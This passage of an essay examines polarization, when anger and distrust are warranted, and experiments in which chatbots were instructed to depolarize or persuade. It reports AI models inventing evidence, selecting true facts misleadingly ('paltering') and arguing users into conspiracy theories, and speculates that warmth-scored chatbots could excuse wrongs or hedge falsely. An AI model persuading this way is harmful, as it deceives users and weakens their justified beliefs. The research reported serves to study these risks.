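Joshi thinks the last explanation is the most promising, though he doubts Haidt's methods. The media networks that Nguyen discusses are another possible explanation, because an audience that trusts sources that don't correct their mistakes could be wrong about many unrelated subjects. This would explain factual errors better than it would explain disagreements about abortion.

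The challenge is strongest against people who are very confident of their party's whole programme. It doesn't apply to people with a mixture of left-wing and right-wing views, and Joshi also exempts libertarians and Marxists, who may derive their views from one core principle. It also gives little reason to doubt a single belief that someone has examined carefully. A person can keep each of her beliefs and still expect at least one to be wrong. If she is 80 percent confident of each of nine unrelated claims, she should think there is only about a 13 percent chance (0.8⁹) that all nine are true.

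Joshi recommends that partisans become less confident and look for the best evidence on the other side. Switching a few opinions at random would not be a reliable way to correct their errors. He also mentions adopting less extreme positions, such as a minimum wage of $12 instead of $15, but his argument is no reason to think that $12 is closer to the right answer. As Westfall notes, it is hard to see why the truth would generally lie in the middle of the positions people happen to be debating.

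### What a democracy can lose when individuals reason well

Polarization might also damage what a society knows without making any individual less rational. In *Democracy and the Epistemic Problems of Political Polarization*, Benson (2023) points out that most voters have always known little about politics. Democracies function despite this because parties, civil servants, expert committees, unions and charities refine public concerns before they become policy. He therefore doubts that individual false beliefs are the main problem.

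Benson is more worried about a loss of variety. A democracy has to discover its problems as well as choose between solutions, and to discover them it needs people who look at society from different perspectives. When politicians frame every issue as "us versus them", citizens tend to adopt one of a few perspectives and miss the problems that can't be seen from any of them. For example, a rancher whose wells are drying up may not complain if worrying about water sounds like something the other party does, even though he might be reasoning well from everything he hears.

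This is a serious objection to the idea that polarization is harmless whenever individuals reason well. But it doesn't support moving everyone toward the centre, which would also reduce the number of perspectives. Benson grants that separate, like-minded groups sometimes add new perspectives. One of his examples is the German environmentalists who developed radical ideas while mainstream politics excluded them.

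### When anger and distrust fit

Hostility raises a further question, because an emotion can be wrong about its object in ways that a belief can't. To be angry with someone is to see them as having done wrong. Anger fits when the person was responsible for a wrong serious enough to deserve that much anger. To distrust someone is to expect them to let you down through dishonesty, indifference or incompetence. Distrust fits when that expectation is accurate, even if the person has done nothing wrong. For example, you can reasonably distrust an honest accountant who keeps losing receipts.

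Whether an emotion fits the situation is a separate question from whether the person's evidence justifies it. Suppose a woman sees a colleague leave her office with her laptop and gets angry, but he was taking it to be repaired at her manager's request. What she saw justified her anger, but the anger didn't fit because he had done nothing wrong. Her anger is the emotional equivalent of a justified false belief, and the remedy for both is to give the person the missing information.

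Fitting anger can also be harmful. A tenant whose landlord has evicted her illegally may have good reason to be furious and still lose her case by shouting at the judge. That risk is a reason to stay calm in court, but it doesn't show that the landlord treated her fairly. Similarly, evidence that partisan hostility damages a country is a reason to reduce it or express it differently, but it doesn't show that the hostile people are mistaken about their opponents.

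Political hostility also has several possible objects. Suppose a state's governing party closes polling stations in districts where the opposition is strong:

| Object of hostility | When it would fit | When it would not |
|---|---|---|
| The conduct | The party closed the stations to keep opponents from voting | The buildings were unsafe, and the state opened others nearby |
| Leaders | They ordered or defended the closures | They opposed the closures or had no say in them |
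| Ordinary voters | They knew about the closures and approved | They never heard about them, or objected but voted for the party for other reasons |

Good reasons for anger at the conduct are weaker reasons for anger at the leaders, and weaker still for anger at the voters. In a two-party system, a vote is poor evidence of what someone approves of, because each party bundles positions on many unrelated issues. A voter who chooses a party mainly for its position on abortion also gets its election policy. She may deserve some blame for accepting harm to other people, but less than the person who ordered the closures. Distrust can extend further than anger, because her neighbour may reasonably expect her to vote for the same party again without thinking her a bad person.

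Survey questions that ask for a warmth rating toward "the other party" combine feelings about all three objects in one number. Someone who gives a low rating, such as 10, may be angry at a few officials with good reason or may feel contempt for the party's seventy million voters.

### Good reasons for hostility

In *Polarization and the Democratic System*, Rostbøll distinguishes the causes of polarization from people's reasons for it. A political scientist might trace a voter's anger to her party identity and her favourite news channel. The voter would point to something her opponents did, such as closing polling stations. Both accounts can be true, and the causal one doesn't show that her reason is bad. If it is a good reason, Rostbøll says, "the problem lies elsewhere than in polarization itself", and an intervention that removed her anger would not reopen the polling stations.

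He also objects to the common idea that a democracy should look for the right level of polarization. Researchers who warn against high polarization without saying which kind they mean risk treating all dissent as a threat and the existing order as the standard of good democracy. Rostbøll thinks a good democracy needs real opposition, clear alternatives, and opponents who treat each other as legitimate rivals instead of enemies to destroy. Hostility can motivate opposition but also undermine respect, so he concludes that affective polarization is not always or only bad for democracy.

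The communication researchers Daniel Kreiss and Shannon McGregor add that treating the two sides as equivalent hides inequality between them. When one group demands a right that another has always had, and that group resists, the distance between them grows. A measure of polarization records this distance but not which group lacks the right. Nguyen's more extreme example is Germany before the Second World War. The country was highly polarized, but the best explanation of the resistance's hatred of the Nazis is that the Nazis were evil. A fall in the resistance's hostility would not have been as good as an equal fall in the Nazis' hostility.

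This argument is persuasive when the inequality is clear. But both sides in a conflict often believe they are the victims, and a group that suffers a real injustice can still be angry at the wrong people. An appeal to inequality therefore needs evidence about who did what, and it doesn't justify every hostile feeling on the disadvantaged side.

Some of the dangers of hostility can also be reduced without reconciliation. Opponents can agree to accept election results, renounce violence and respect each other's rights while continuing to dislike each other. This depolarizes their conduct more than their feelings, so people with a real grievance don't have to forgive anyone before the wrong has been put right. The mutual respect that Rostbøll defends requires no more than this conduct. Warmer feelings are no substitute for such an agreement, since most treatments in the 2024 megastudy reduced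 hostility without detectably reducing support for undemocratic practices.

This approach may be unstable, because people who despise their opponents have a constant motive to break such an agreement when they can get away with it.

### Talisse's case for civic friendship

Talisse thinks democracy needs what he calls civic friendship. As Nguyen explains it, civic friends respect each other as fellow citizens who deserve an equal role in governing, even if they feel no affection for each other. Without that respect, people who lose a vote have little reason to accept laws they disagree with.

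Americans used to develop this respect partly by accident. They met at children's baseball games or while volunteering at a soup kitchen, often without knowing each other's politics, and came to see each other as good parents or reliable colleagues. Such meetings are rarer now that neighbourhoods, workplaces and even tote bags signal which party people support. Talisse doubts that more political debate would help. He recommends activities in which people don't know each other's politics, such as picking up litter, teaching someone to read or joining a bowling league.

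Learning that an opponent is a devoted father doesn't refute any well-founded complaint about his party, but it does count against the idea that its voters are all monsters. It therefore addresses the least reliable kind of hostility, which spreads from leaders to everyone who votes for them, without requiring anyone to give up a belief. This is consistent with Santoro and Broockman's finding that conversations between opponents raised warmth when they were not about politics.

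Nguyen doubts that shared activities would reduce hostility that comes from propaganda. If your neighbour believes that you support a cabal of satanic paedophiles, it won't matter much that your children play on the same team. Given that belief, he is sensible to be vigilant, so someone would have to correct the belief first. Talisse could answer that people believe such stories only about those they never meet. Nguyen takes this possibility seriously and thinks the evidence in the two books can't settle whether the distance or the propaganda came first.

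Much ordinary hostility also seems to rest partly on false beliefs, since partisans in several experiments exaggerated how extreme or undemocratic their opponents were. Hostility based on such a mistake doesn't fit its target, even if the person was justified in believing what she had heard. This is the best argument for trying to reduce hostility, and it applies equally to both sides of a conflict, including the disadvantaged one. But a survey that finds the average partisan mistaken doesn't show that a particular person is, and some people dislike their opponents for what those opponents are actually like.

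### What it takes to call hostility unwarranted

Anyone who wants to call a particular person's hostility unwarranted first has to find out whom it is directed at and why. They then have to show at least one of the following:

- The belief behind it is false, or the person's evidence doesn't support it.
- The conduct she objects to was not wrong. This is a moral judgment, and no poll or police record can settle it alone.
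- The people she is hostile to were not responsible for it.
- Her hostility is out of proportion to the offence, or has outlasted an adequate apology or remedy.

Strong feelings, views far from the political centre, and friends who all feel the same way aren't enough to show that a person's beliefs or hostility are unjustified. Nor is it enough that her opponents hate her just as much, since one side may have better reasons than the other.

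The woman in the earlier example thinks that 60 percent of the other party's voters want to abolish the police, when the true figure is 15 percent. If she dislikes those voters for that reason alone, the poll is enough to show that her hostility toward 85 percent of them is unwarranted. Whether she is right to be hostile toward the other 15 percent depends on whether it is wrong to want to abolish the police, and how wrong, which the poll doesn't measure.

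## When would pressure to depolarize move people away from justified beliefs?

A chatbot that tries to reduce polarization can leave people with less justified beliefs if it pushes them in a set direction regardless of their reasons for their views. The chatbot in Walter's experiment on Ukraine is a good example because he published its full instructions.

### Persuading both sides toward the middle

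Walter ran this experiment in December 2024 with 811 US adults, none of whom started at the middle option, "keep the current level of support". About half of them talked with GPT-4o, instructed to bring them to that option, or at least one step closer if someone at either end of the scale refused to go that far.

The chatbot's instructions listed different arguments for each side. The list for people who wanted less support for Ukraine included the claim that "we don't pay all that much", about 0.35 percent of US GDP, and appealed to a moral duty to help Ukrainians. The list for people who wanted more support included "we pay a lot", about $175 billion, and appealed to a moral duty to end the dying. Walter fact-checked the arguments, and both figures can be true, since the first covers bilateral aid up to June 2024 and the second covers all support up to November. But the instructions matched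 each participant with the figure that would push them toward the middle.

Of the people who talked to this chatbot, 32.8 percent moved closer to the middle, compared with 9.1 percent of the control group. Most people in both groups kept their original answer, but in the chatbot group the gap between the average liberal and the average conservative shrank by 15 percent, from 1.86 points to 1.58. The control group's gap barely changed.

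The effect was still statistically significant about a month later, when Walter asked the same question in a survey disguised as an unrelated study. About 70 percent of participants answered it. Their opinions had initially shifted by nearly the same amount as the full sample's, so selective dropout probably doesn't explain the result. The chatbot therefore had a lasting effect on opinions, although it had not detectably changed feelings toward opponents.

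The control chatbot was instructed to strengthen people's existing opinions. If it had pushed people further from the middle, some of these comparisons would overstate the depolarizing chatbot's effect. That doesn't seem to have happened, because 84 percent of the control group kept the same answer, and slightly more of the rest moved toward the middle than away from it.

The confidence ratings are harder to interpret. People who talked to the depolarizing chatbot ended up slightly less certain than the control group, but this could be because the depolarizing chatbot raised doubts or because the control group's chatbot removed them. They also enjoyed the conversation less and trusted the chatbot less, perhaps just because people prefer a chatbot that agrees with them.

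In August 2025, Walter ran a second experiment with 838 people on whether the US should admit fewer immigrants each year. The middle option was "in between". Some participants talked with GPT-4o, and others talked with a person from the other side who would earn a dollar for moving them toward the middle. A third group read a fixed list of arguments for and against.

| Method | Average fall in distance from the middle (scale points) |
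|---|---|
| List of arguments | 0.24 |
| GPT-4o | 0.14 |
| Human persuader | 0.10 (not statistically significant) |

The differences between the three methods were not statistically significant. Everyone in this experiment received some form of persuasion, so part of each fall might have happened anyway. Warmth toward opponents rose by 2.5 points out of 100 after the chatbot conversations, just short of statistical significance. It fell by a similar amount after the conversations with people, which was also not significant.

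In both experiments, the target was the middle of a scale that Walter had written. In an earlier version of the paper, he calls this choice "debatable" and contrasts it with research on conspiracy theories. He writes that science strongly supports one answer about the moon landings, whereas opinions about aid to Ukraine are partly about values. He defends the middle option partly by arguing that people tend to prefer the status quo. This preference may explain why many people accept current policy, but it isn't evidence that current policy is best.

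Changing the other options on a questionnaire can also move the middle. If the highest option on the Ukraine scale had been to send American troops, a large increase in aid would have looked more moderate. The political centre also differs between countries. Menzner and Leidner (2026) note in *The Table of Media Bias Elements* that universal healthcare is a left-wing position in the US but has support from mainstream conservative parties in many European countries. A chatbot that used an American scale in Germany could pull a conservative toward a position that few politicians in her party hold.

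### When does moving toward the middle increase error?

A policy question may have no correct answer, so the effect on accuracy is easier to see with a factual claim. Suppose a chatbot moves a person's confidence *b* a fraction λ of the way toward a midpoint *m*. Her new confidence is

*b′* = *b* + λ(*m* − *b*)

As in the formula for factual correction, her error is the distance between her confidence and *e*, the confidence that the evidence supports. If the conversation adds no evidence, her error grows exactly when *e* is closer to her old confidence than to her new one. The point halfway between the two is

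*h* = *b* + λ(*m* − *b*)/2

Moving toward the midpoint increases her error if she started above it and *e* is greater than *h*, or if she started below it and *e* is less than *h*.

If a chatbot moves someone who is 90 percent confident a fifth of the way toward 50, her confidence falls to 82 percent. The midpoint between her old and new confidence is 86 percent. The last column of the table shows the result if the chatbot moved her all the way to 50.

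| Confidence the evidence supports | Error at 90 | Error at 82 (λ = 0.2) | Error at 50 (λ = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95 | 5 | 13 | 45 |
| 86 | 4 | 4 | 36 |
| 75 | 15 | 7 | 25 |
| 60 | 30 | 22 | 10 |

If the evidence supports 95, even the small move makes her less accurate. If it supports 60, both moves make her more accurate. If it supports 75, the small move helps, but going all the way to 50 leaves her less accurate than before.

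Overshooting is a realistic worry even when the average effect is small. The liberal–conservative gap in Walter's study shrank by 15 percent, but most people did not move and some went all the way to the target. After the conversations, 7.5 times as many people chose the middle option in the depolarizing group as in the control group.

People are often overconfident, so the formula doesn't show that moving them toward the middle usually makes them less accurate. If the claims that people are 90 percent sure of turn out to be true only 70 percent of the time, moving everyone from 90 to 82 percent makes their confidence more realistic on average. But it also lowers the confidence of people who had good evidence for 95 percent.

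Suppose there is also a second camp of equal size that is only 10 percent confident, although the evidence supports 95 percent. The chatbot moves each camp a fifth of the way toward 50 percent.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence of the first camp | 90 | 82 |
| Confidence of the second camp | 10 | 18 |
| Distance between the camps | 80 | 64 |
| Error of the first camp | 5 | 13 |
| Error of the second camp | 85 | 77 |
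| Average error | 45 | 45 |

The camps are now a fifth closer together, but the average error is unchanged because half the people lost as much accuracy as the other half gained. The average error would have risen from 25 to 29 if three quarters of the people had started in the better-informed camp, and fallen from 65 to 61 if three quarters had started in the other camp.

A chatbot could have brought the camps about as close by correcting only the second camp, which was badly wrong. Moving that camp a fifth of the way from 10 toward the evidence would take it to 27, reducing the distance between the camps to 63 and the average error to 36.5. A score based only on the distance between the camps would be almost the same for both outcomes.

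Even a score that includes accuracy can hide the loss. Some scoring rules square each error before averaging, which gives large errors extra weight. Under such a rule, moving both camps toward 50 looks like an improvement because the average squared error falls from 3,625 to 3,049, even though the chatbot has made half its users less accurate. A developer has to look at each camp separately to notice this.

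### How a goal of warmth could change beliefs

A chatbot that aims to make people like their opponents more doesn't need to move their opinions toward a midpoint, or change them at all. Kim and colleagues raised warmth toward opponents without changing opinions, as did Santoro and Broockman. But if developers score the chatbot only on warmth, a misleading reply scores as well as an honest one that makes the user feel equally warm. This could weaken justified beliefs in at least three ways.

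**Excusing what opponents did.** Anger usually fades when a person accepts an excuse for what made her angry. Suppose that, in the earlier example of the closed polling stations, leaked emails show that officials wanted to lower turnout in opposition districts, and a user who has read them is furious. A chatbot might tell her that the buildings were probably unsafe and that running elections is hard. If she believes it, she will feel warmer toward her opponents, but she will have given up a belief her evidence supports. The chatbot could instead tell her, if it is true, that most of the party's voters never heard about the closures. That might also make her feel warmer, without excusing the officials.

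This is conjecture, because the warmth experiments above did not test whether chatbots make excuses for opponents or whether users accept those excuses. Broockman, Kalla and Westwood's null results are some evidence that warmth by itself doesn't make people more forgiving, but a chatbot that offers a specific excuse also gives people a reason to forgive.

**Increasing trust in unreliable sources.** People who like a group more may also believe more of what it says. This would make a user better informed if she had been dismissing accurate reports because they came from the other party. But if that party's favourite outlets repeat false stories without correcting them, as Nguyen thinks right-wing American outlets did in 2016, her distrust is reasonable and losing it would make her beliefs less accurate.

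In the 2024 megastudy, treatments that reduced hostility also tended to make people less sceptical of facts that suited the other party, which is some correlational evidence for the first step. Such treatments might also make people less sceptical of the other party's false claims, but this is conjecture.

**Hedging claims that have strong support.** A chatbot can avoid an argument by saying that the evidence is mixed when it isn't. If a user wrongly thinks that millions of noncitizens vote in US elections, "people disagree about the numbers" is friendlier than "the records show very few cases". But a user who already knows that such cases are rare may begin to doubt it after reading the friendlier answer.

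Hruschka and Appel ran the closest test, in which a listening chatbot instructed to hedge made people warmer toward opponents. But the chatbot also asked questions, which may explain the warmth, and the researchers did not measure confidence in well-supported facts. The study therefore provides some evidence that hedging may make people warmer toward opponents, but it is conjecture that hedging also weakens justified beliefs.

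Some hedging is harmless. "I may have misunderstood what worries you, but the records show very few cases" politely expresses doubt about whether the speaker understood the user's concern, without casting doubt on the records. A developer who wants courtesy without false balance could ask for this kind of hedge, but couldn't tell it from misleading hedges by a warmth score alone.

More direct evidence shows that chatbots can become less accurate when developers try to increase their effect on users. *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* reports three experiments with 76,977 participants, 19 language models and 707 political issues. The researchers checked 466,769 of the models' claims. Special training made models up to 51 percent more persuasive, and better prompting made them up to 27 percent more persuasive. Where these methods increased persuasiveness,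 they also made the models' claims less accurate. The experiments tested attempts to change opinions, so the same might not happen when a chatbot is trained to increase users' warmth toward opponents. But a developer who trained a chatbot that way would have good reason to check its facts.

### Climate change, coal and the Dreyfus affair

The effect of pressure to depolarize depends on the kind of disagreement. Some disagreements are about factual questions on which the evidence strongly favours one side. Suppose the evidence supports 98 percent confidence that human activity caused most of the warming since 1950. Ruth is 97 percent confident, and her neighbour Paul is 20 percent confident. A chatbot that moved both of them a fifth of the way toward 50 percent would leave Ruth at about 88 and Paul at 26. Paul would be slightly less wrong, but Ruth would have more doubt than the evidence justifies.

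A score based on the distance between Ruth and Paul would also reward the chatbot for moving only Ruth. If she is more open to persuasion than Paul, training on that score could teach the chatbot to focus on people like her, even though she has less to correct.

If Ruth thinks her neighbour Paul denies the science because he doesn't care about her grandchildren, she may be wrong. He may have heard about the climate mainly from people he trusts on everything else. Learning this could make her less hostile toward him while she remains 97 percent confident about the warming.

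Two people can agree on the facts but weigh them differently. For example, they might both accept that coal is warming the planet and expect that closing their region's coal plants early would raise electricity bills by 10 percent. One wants to close the plants within five years because she cares most about the climate, while the other wants to wait 25 years because he cares most about households that struggle to pay their bills.

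Neither of them had made a factual error, so a chatbot that brought both to 15 years would not be correcting one. The formula for error doesn't apply, since there is no agreed value of *e*. The objection is that their opinions would no longer follow from what they care about. She still cares most about the climate and would still pay the higher bills, so she has no reason to prefer 15 years to five. If the chatbot had shown them that closing the plants within five years would cause blackouts, she would have a reason to change her date, but he would still have no reason to move from 25 years to 15.

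They might still do well to compromise on 15 years. Each could accept that date while thinking another would be better. Rostbøll distinguishes this willingness to compromise from holding moderate opinions, and a chatbot could encourage it without trying to change what either of them thinks is best.

Westfall's doubt that the truth generally lies in the middle also applies to questions of value, even if those questions have correct answers and people are often overconfident about them. The person who wants to close the plants in five years should hear the best case for waiting. She might then reasonably choose ten years, stay at five, or even move to three because she found the case weak.

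The Dreyfus affair divided families and led to antisemitic riots, but one side was right about the central question. In 1894, a French court martial convicted Alfred Dreyfus, an innocent Jewish army officer, of passing secrets to Germany. By 1899, the public knew that an intelligence officer had forged evidence against him, and his supporters had identified the real author of the document used to convict him.

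A second court martial that year reached something close to a compromise. It found Dreyfus guilty again, but with "extenuating circumstances", and reduced his sentence from life to ten years. The president soon pardoned him, and parliament then passed an amnesty that also protected officers who had helped frame him. A higher court cleared him only in 1906.

If a chatbot in 1899 had persuaded both camps to accept the court's position that Dreyfus was guilty with extenuating circumstances, it would have reduced polarization but made his supporters less accurate, because he was innocent. It might also have reduced their justified anger at the officers who forged the evidence.

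Calming the country still had value, since people had been attacked in the streets. A chatbot could have pursued that without weakening anyone's belief in Dreyfus's innocence, by arguing against violence or telling his supporters that most soldiers and Catholics had no part in the forgery. Correcting his opponents' false belief that he was a traitor would also have helped reduce hostility, because that belief was one of the reasons people gave for hating Jews.

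But it's easier to tell who was right in hindsight. In early 1895, most French people who had followed the case thought Dreyfus was guilty, including Georges Clemenceau, who later became one of his best-known defenders. The first court had convicted him unanimously, and the public did not know that the army had shown the judges a file that the defence never saw. An ordinary newspaper reader was therefore justified in believing that Dreyfus was guilty, even though the belief was false.

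If a chatbot had pulled such readers toward 50 percent confidence without telling them anything new, it would have brought them closer to the truth by luck. They would have been less confident than their evidence justified, and no better equipped to judge the next trial. Pressure to depolarize can therefore move a person closer to the truth but further from a justified belief. Telling the readers about the secret file would have done better on both counts, because it would have given them a good reason to doubt the verdict.

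### What if the moderation comes from information?

In the examples so far, the chatbot changed people's confidence without changing their evidence. But real conversations usually contain information, which can give people good reasons to become more moderate. Suppose a woman is 90 percent confident in a claim because of an early report, and a chatbot shows her later figures that support only 60 percent confidence. If she drops to 82 percent, she has moved toward both the middle and the evidence, though the new figures justify a larger drop.

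*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) reports that AI advice can have a moderating effect even when nobody asks for one. The study gave 1,510 US adults ten decisions each from a set of 30. Some had a correct answer, such as estimating a tax bill, while others depended on preferences, such as how much of a contest winner's prize to give to the loser. Participants said which way they were leaning, then either decided alone or first discussed the decision with GPT-4o or GPT-5.2 for a few minutes.

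The researchers measured polarization as the gap between the average choices of people who initially leaned in opposite directions. Without AI, this gap was about one standard deviation. The conversations reduced it by 0.22 standard deviations, or about a fifth. Of the 249 researchers whom Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed, 82 percent had predicted that the conversations would instead push people further apart.

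The prediction was reasonable, because about 62 percent of the considerations the AI raised favoured the way the participant was already leaning. Conlon and Schwardmann think the remaining considerations mattered more because participants had often overlooked them. Someone leaning toward keeping all the money has probably already thought of the reasons to keep it.

Two further results support this explanation. People's errors on questions with a correct answer were 0.12 standard deviations smaller after they talked with the AI. The gap also did not detectably shrink when the researchers told the AI to help participants feel confident in their leaning, which made it raise fewer opposing considerations. Walter's control chatbot had very similar instructions and also left people's positions almost unchanged.

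Participants also became more certain of their decisions, but this is weaker evidence that they had learned something. The version that encouraged people's existing leanings increased certainty more than the ordinary version did, even though it seemed to reduce errors less. Flattery, as well as information, can make people feel more certain after a conversation.

Some of Walter's results also fit the view that information causes moderation. In his immigration experiment, people who read arguments for and against moved toward the middle at least as far as those who talked to the chatbot, even though no one tried to persuade them in conversation. Walter also reports that people who said they had learned more moved further toward the middle, but another of his analyses gives the opposite result, so this is weak evidence.

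Conlon and Schwardmann's ordinary AI had no instructions about which way to move anyone, so participants could become more moderate or more extreme depending on what it told them. Walter gave his chatbot a conclusion in advance, with arguments for reaching it from either side. Each argument may have been accurate, and some participants probably learned from them. But someone who wanted more aid and knew only the $175 billion figure would also need the 0.35 percent figure to judge whether the US was spending a lot.

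Conlon and Schwardmann's result also may not extend to political conflict. Most of their tasks were about money, forecasting or games with strangers. The closest to politics asked participants to rate a hypothetical policy that would raise household incomes by $5,000 and cause 10 percent inflation, a question that few people become hostile over. Conlon and Schwardmann say that flattering advice may do more harm when a decision involves someone's identity. They cite work by Rathje and colleagues, who found no effect of standard chatbots on attitudes toward four highly polarized political issues.

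The average improvement in accuracy also doesn't show whether people who started out right stayed right. To find out whether a chatbot informs people or just moves them toward the middle, researchers could choose factual questions on which one camp is clearly right and report the results for each camp separately. If the chatbot is informing people, the mistaken camp should move a lot, and the other should stay as confident as it was or become more so. If both camps move toward the middle, the chatbot is weakening justified beliefs.

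## Does tying the dialogue to accuracy prevent misleading persuasion?

A target tied to accuracy would stop rewarding a chatbot for moving everyone toward the middle. It would penalize the chatbot for weakening Ruth's well-founded belief about climate change, or for persuading someone that the officials who closed polling stations had innocent motives when their leaked emails show otherwise.

Even if the reference standard were always right and undisputed, the target would be hard to apply, because developers rarely know how confident each user was before and after a conversation. Checking whether the chatbot's statements are true is much easier, but true statements can mislead people.

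### Three meanings of accuracy

A demand that a chatbot be accurate can mean any of these requirements:

- Each statement it makes is true.
- The statements it selects are representative of the evidence as a whole.
- The listener's confidence ends up closer to what the evidence supports.

Suppose a state stops requiring bail for minor offences, and a user is 50 percent confident that this increased reoffending. Figures from ten counties show that reoffending rose in three and fell in seven. To keep the calculation simple, assume that the policy either raised or lowered reoffending everywhere, and that each county's figures independently have a 70 percent chance of pointing the right way. Each rise then multiplies the odds that the policy increased reoffending by 0.7/0.3, or 7/3, and each fall divides them by the same amount. Starting from even odds, the full evidence gives

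(7/3)³ × (3/7)⁷ = (3/7)⁴ ≈ 0.034

which is about 3 percent confidence. The table shows where the user ends up if she believes what the chatbot tells her and treats the counties it mentions as typical.

| What the chatbot tells her | True? | Her confidence | Distance from the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | – | 50 | 47 |
| Reoffending rose in Adams, Baker and Clay counties | Yes | 93 | 90 |
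| It rose in those three and fell in three others | Yes | 50 | 47 |
| It rose in three counties and fell in seven | Yes | 3 | 0 |
| It fell in all ten | No | Below 1 | 3 |

If the AI names only the three counties where reoffending rose, her error nearly doubles, although every statement is true. Naming three counties on each side doesn't reduce her error, because a representative selection has to favor one side as heavily as the full evidence does. The lie in the last row leaves her confidence close to correct, so a developer who scored only her final belief would reward it, even though she would now be wrong about three counties.

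If she had known that the chatbot would name three rises whenever it could find them, she should have moved only to about 62 percent. But users rarely know how a chatbot chose its facts. A fair summary can also fail to help, for instance if the listener suspects the chatbot of bias and ignores the summary.

True statements can mislead in other ways. Stray (2025), in *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI*, mentions framing, questioning the credibility of sources, and claiming that some facts matter more than others. He also rejects the idea of training a chatbot to have no effect on anyone's opinions, because such a chatbot would have to hide or argue against any good reason for people to change their minds.

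### Arguing for and against conspiracy theories

Most of the debunking experiments tested only persuasion away from conspiracy theories. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, tested both directions in four studies with 3,996 US adults. (An earlier version was titled *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies*.) Each participant named a theory they were unsure about, and only those who rated it between 25 and 75 out of 100 continued. The researchers then randomly assigned them to a model that argued for the theory or one that argued against it.

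Choosing uncertain people made the comparison fair, since committed believers and sceptics differ in many other ways. The experiment had no control group because earlier experiments had found almost no change in belief after unrelated conversations.

In the first two studies, the instructions allowed the model to invent evidence. In the third, they required it to use only accurate and truthful arguments while still trying to persuade. An AI system with web search then rated the model's factual claims.

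| Study | Model | Change in belief, arguing for | Change in belief, arguing against | False claims, arguing for | False claims, arguing against |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | GPT-4o without its usual safeguards | +13.6 | −12.1 | 26.5% | 11.8% |
| 2 | Standard GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 | 22.8% | 4.5% |
| 3 | Standard GPT-4o, told to use only true claims | +4.6 | −11.0 | 5.9% | 4.0% |

When the model could lie, arguing for a theory raised belief in it about as much as arguing against it lowered belief, and the small differences in the first two studies could easily be due to chance. However, large shifts toward the truth were more common than large shifts away from it. In the first study, 16 percent of people who heard the case against their theory moved at least 40 points in the model's direction, compared with 7 percent of those who heard the case for it.

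Participants in the first study thought more highly of the chatbot if it misled them. Those who heard the case for their theory rated the arguments as stronger and reported learning more new information, and their trust in AI rose more. A company that used such ratings to judge whether its assistant was informing people would have favoured the misleading version.

The researchers told everyone who had read the case for a theory that it probably contained false claims, and a new chatbot with access to the transcript refuted those claims. Belief then fell by 19.2 points in the first study, ending 5.8 points below its original level, and by 15.4 points in the second, ending 3.2 points below.

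This shows that people can give up a belief that an AI has just talked them into. But the correction came within minutes, and participants were told that the first chatbot might have deceived them. Outside an experiment, someone would first have to notice that a conversation had been misleading.

### What happened when the model could use only true claims

Telling the model to be truthful reduced the effect of its arguments for a theory by about two thirds, but its arguments against a theory worked about as well as before. This is encouraging for such a simple instruction, and it suggests that the model could identify which of its claims were doubtful.

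Some of the reduction came from conversations in which the model didn't follow its instructions. When told to argue for the theory, it made no real attempt about 15 percent of the time. The researchers read 60 of these conversations and found that the model often began presenting accurate facts and ended up arguing against the theory. Belief fell by an average of 14.4 points in such conversations. When the model did argue for the theory, its effect was still 64 percent as large as the standard model's in the second study.

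Costello and colleagues also limited the comparison to conversations in which the model was willing to argue for the theory, or would have been if asked. Truthful arguments for a theory were still 3.1 points weaker than truthful arguments against one, but the 95 percent confidence interval (0.1 to 6.1) barely excludes zero. They had not preregistered the third study separately, and they recruited its participants separately from those in the second, so comparing the two studies is less reliable than comparing randomly assigned groups.

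Misleading people doesn't seem to have required false claims. In the quarter of conversations with the most accurate claims, arguing for a theory raised belief by 10.7 points in the first study and 11.5 in the second, not much less than in those studies overall. The researchers call misleading people with true statements "paltering". For example, a chatbot arguing for chemtrails, the theory that aircraft secretly spray chemicals on the population, could truthfully say that the US Navy secretly sprayed bacteria over San Francisco in 1950. It would mislead by leaving out that the trails behind aircraft are mostly ice crystals that form from water vapour in the exhaust.

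An instruction to say only true things rules out false statements, but not a misleading selection of true ones. It also makes a misleading message harder to correct, since the message may contain no false claim to refute.

The fourth study compared four newer models, again with instructions that allowed them to invent evidence. Arguing for a theory raised belief by 23.2 points with Claude Opus 4.6, 20.9 with Grok 4 and 16.1 with Gemini 3 Pro. The more persuasive models had lower shares of false claims, with 41 percent for Claude, 82 percent for Grok and 89 percent for Gemini. This pattern fits the idea that lies aren't what persuades people, but it doesn't show that lying is counterproductive, because the models differ in many respects.

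GPT-5.2 mostly ignored the instruction and argued against the theory, which lowered belief by 14.0 points. Some models therefore resist requests to mislead even when not specially instructed to. But nearly all the theories were false, so the study can't show whether GPT-5.2 was following the evidence or would argue against any conspiracy theory, including a true one.

The truth had a clearer advantage in what people said they would post on social media. Among people who heard the case against their theory, the share who would post in its favour fell by 24 percentage points. Among those who heard the case for it, that share rose by less than 9 points with Claude, Grok and Gemini, and fell by 21 points with GPT-5.2, which mostly argued against the theory anyway. Perhaps people are more careful about what they tell others than about what they believe.

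### Do persuasive chatbots say more false things?

The experiments with 76,977 people mentioned earlier help explain why AI dialogue can persuade without being accurate. In these experiments, reported in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had models argue for assigned positions on political issues with British adults. The best predictor of a model's persuasiveness was how many checkable claims it made. This number accounted for 44 percent of the variation in persuasiveness between experimental conditions, and each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion on a 100-point scale.

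Overall, 81 percent of the claims were accurate. But accuracy often fell when the researchers told models to focus on facts and evidence, the most persuasive strategy they tried. For a March 2025 version of GPT-4o, 62 percent of claims were accurate with this instruction, compared with 78 percent with the others. That version was also 3.5 points more persuasive than one from August 2024, and its share of accurate claims was 12.5 percentage points lower.

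Persuasion and accuracy don't always trade off. Among models with the same additional training, larger ones were more persuasive and more accurate. Training open models to imitate successful conversations made their claims more accurate but did not make the models detectably more persuasive.

The falsehoods could have made the models more persuasive, or they could be a by-product of trying to say more. Hackenburg and colleagues favour the second explanation. Telling one model to fabricate information didn't make it more persuasive. Across all conditions, the number of inaccurate claims also didn't predict persuasion after they controlled for the total number of claims. The fabrication test is weak because it raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points, but the third study of conspiracy theories also supports the second explanation.

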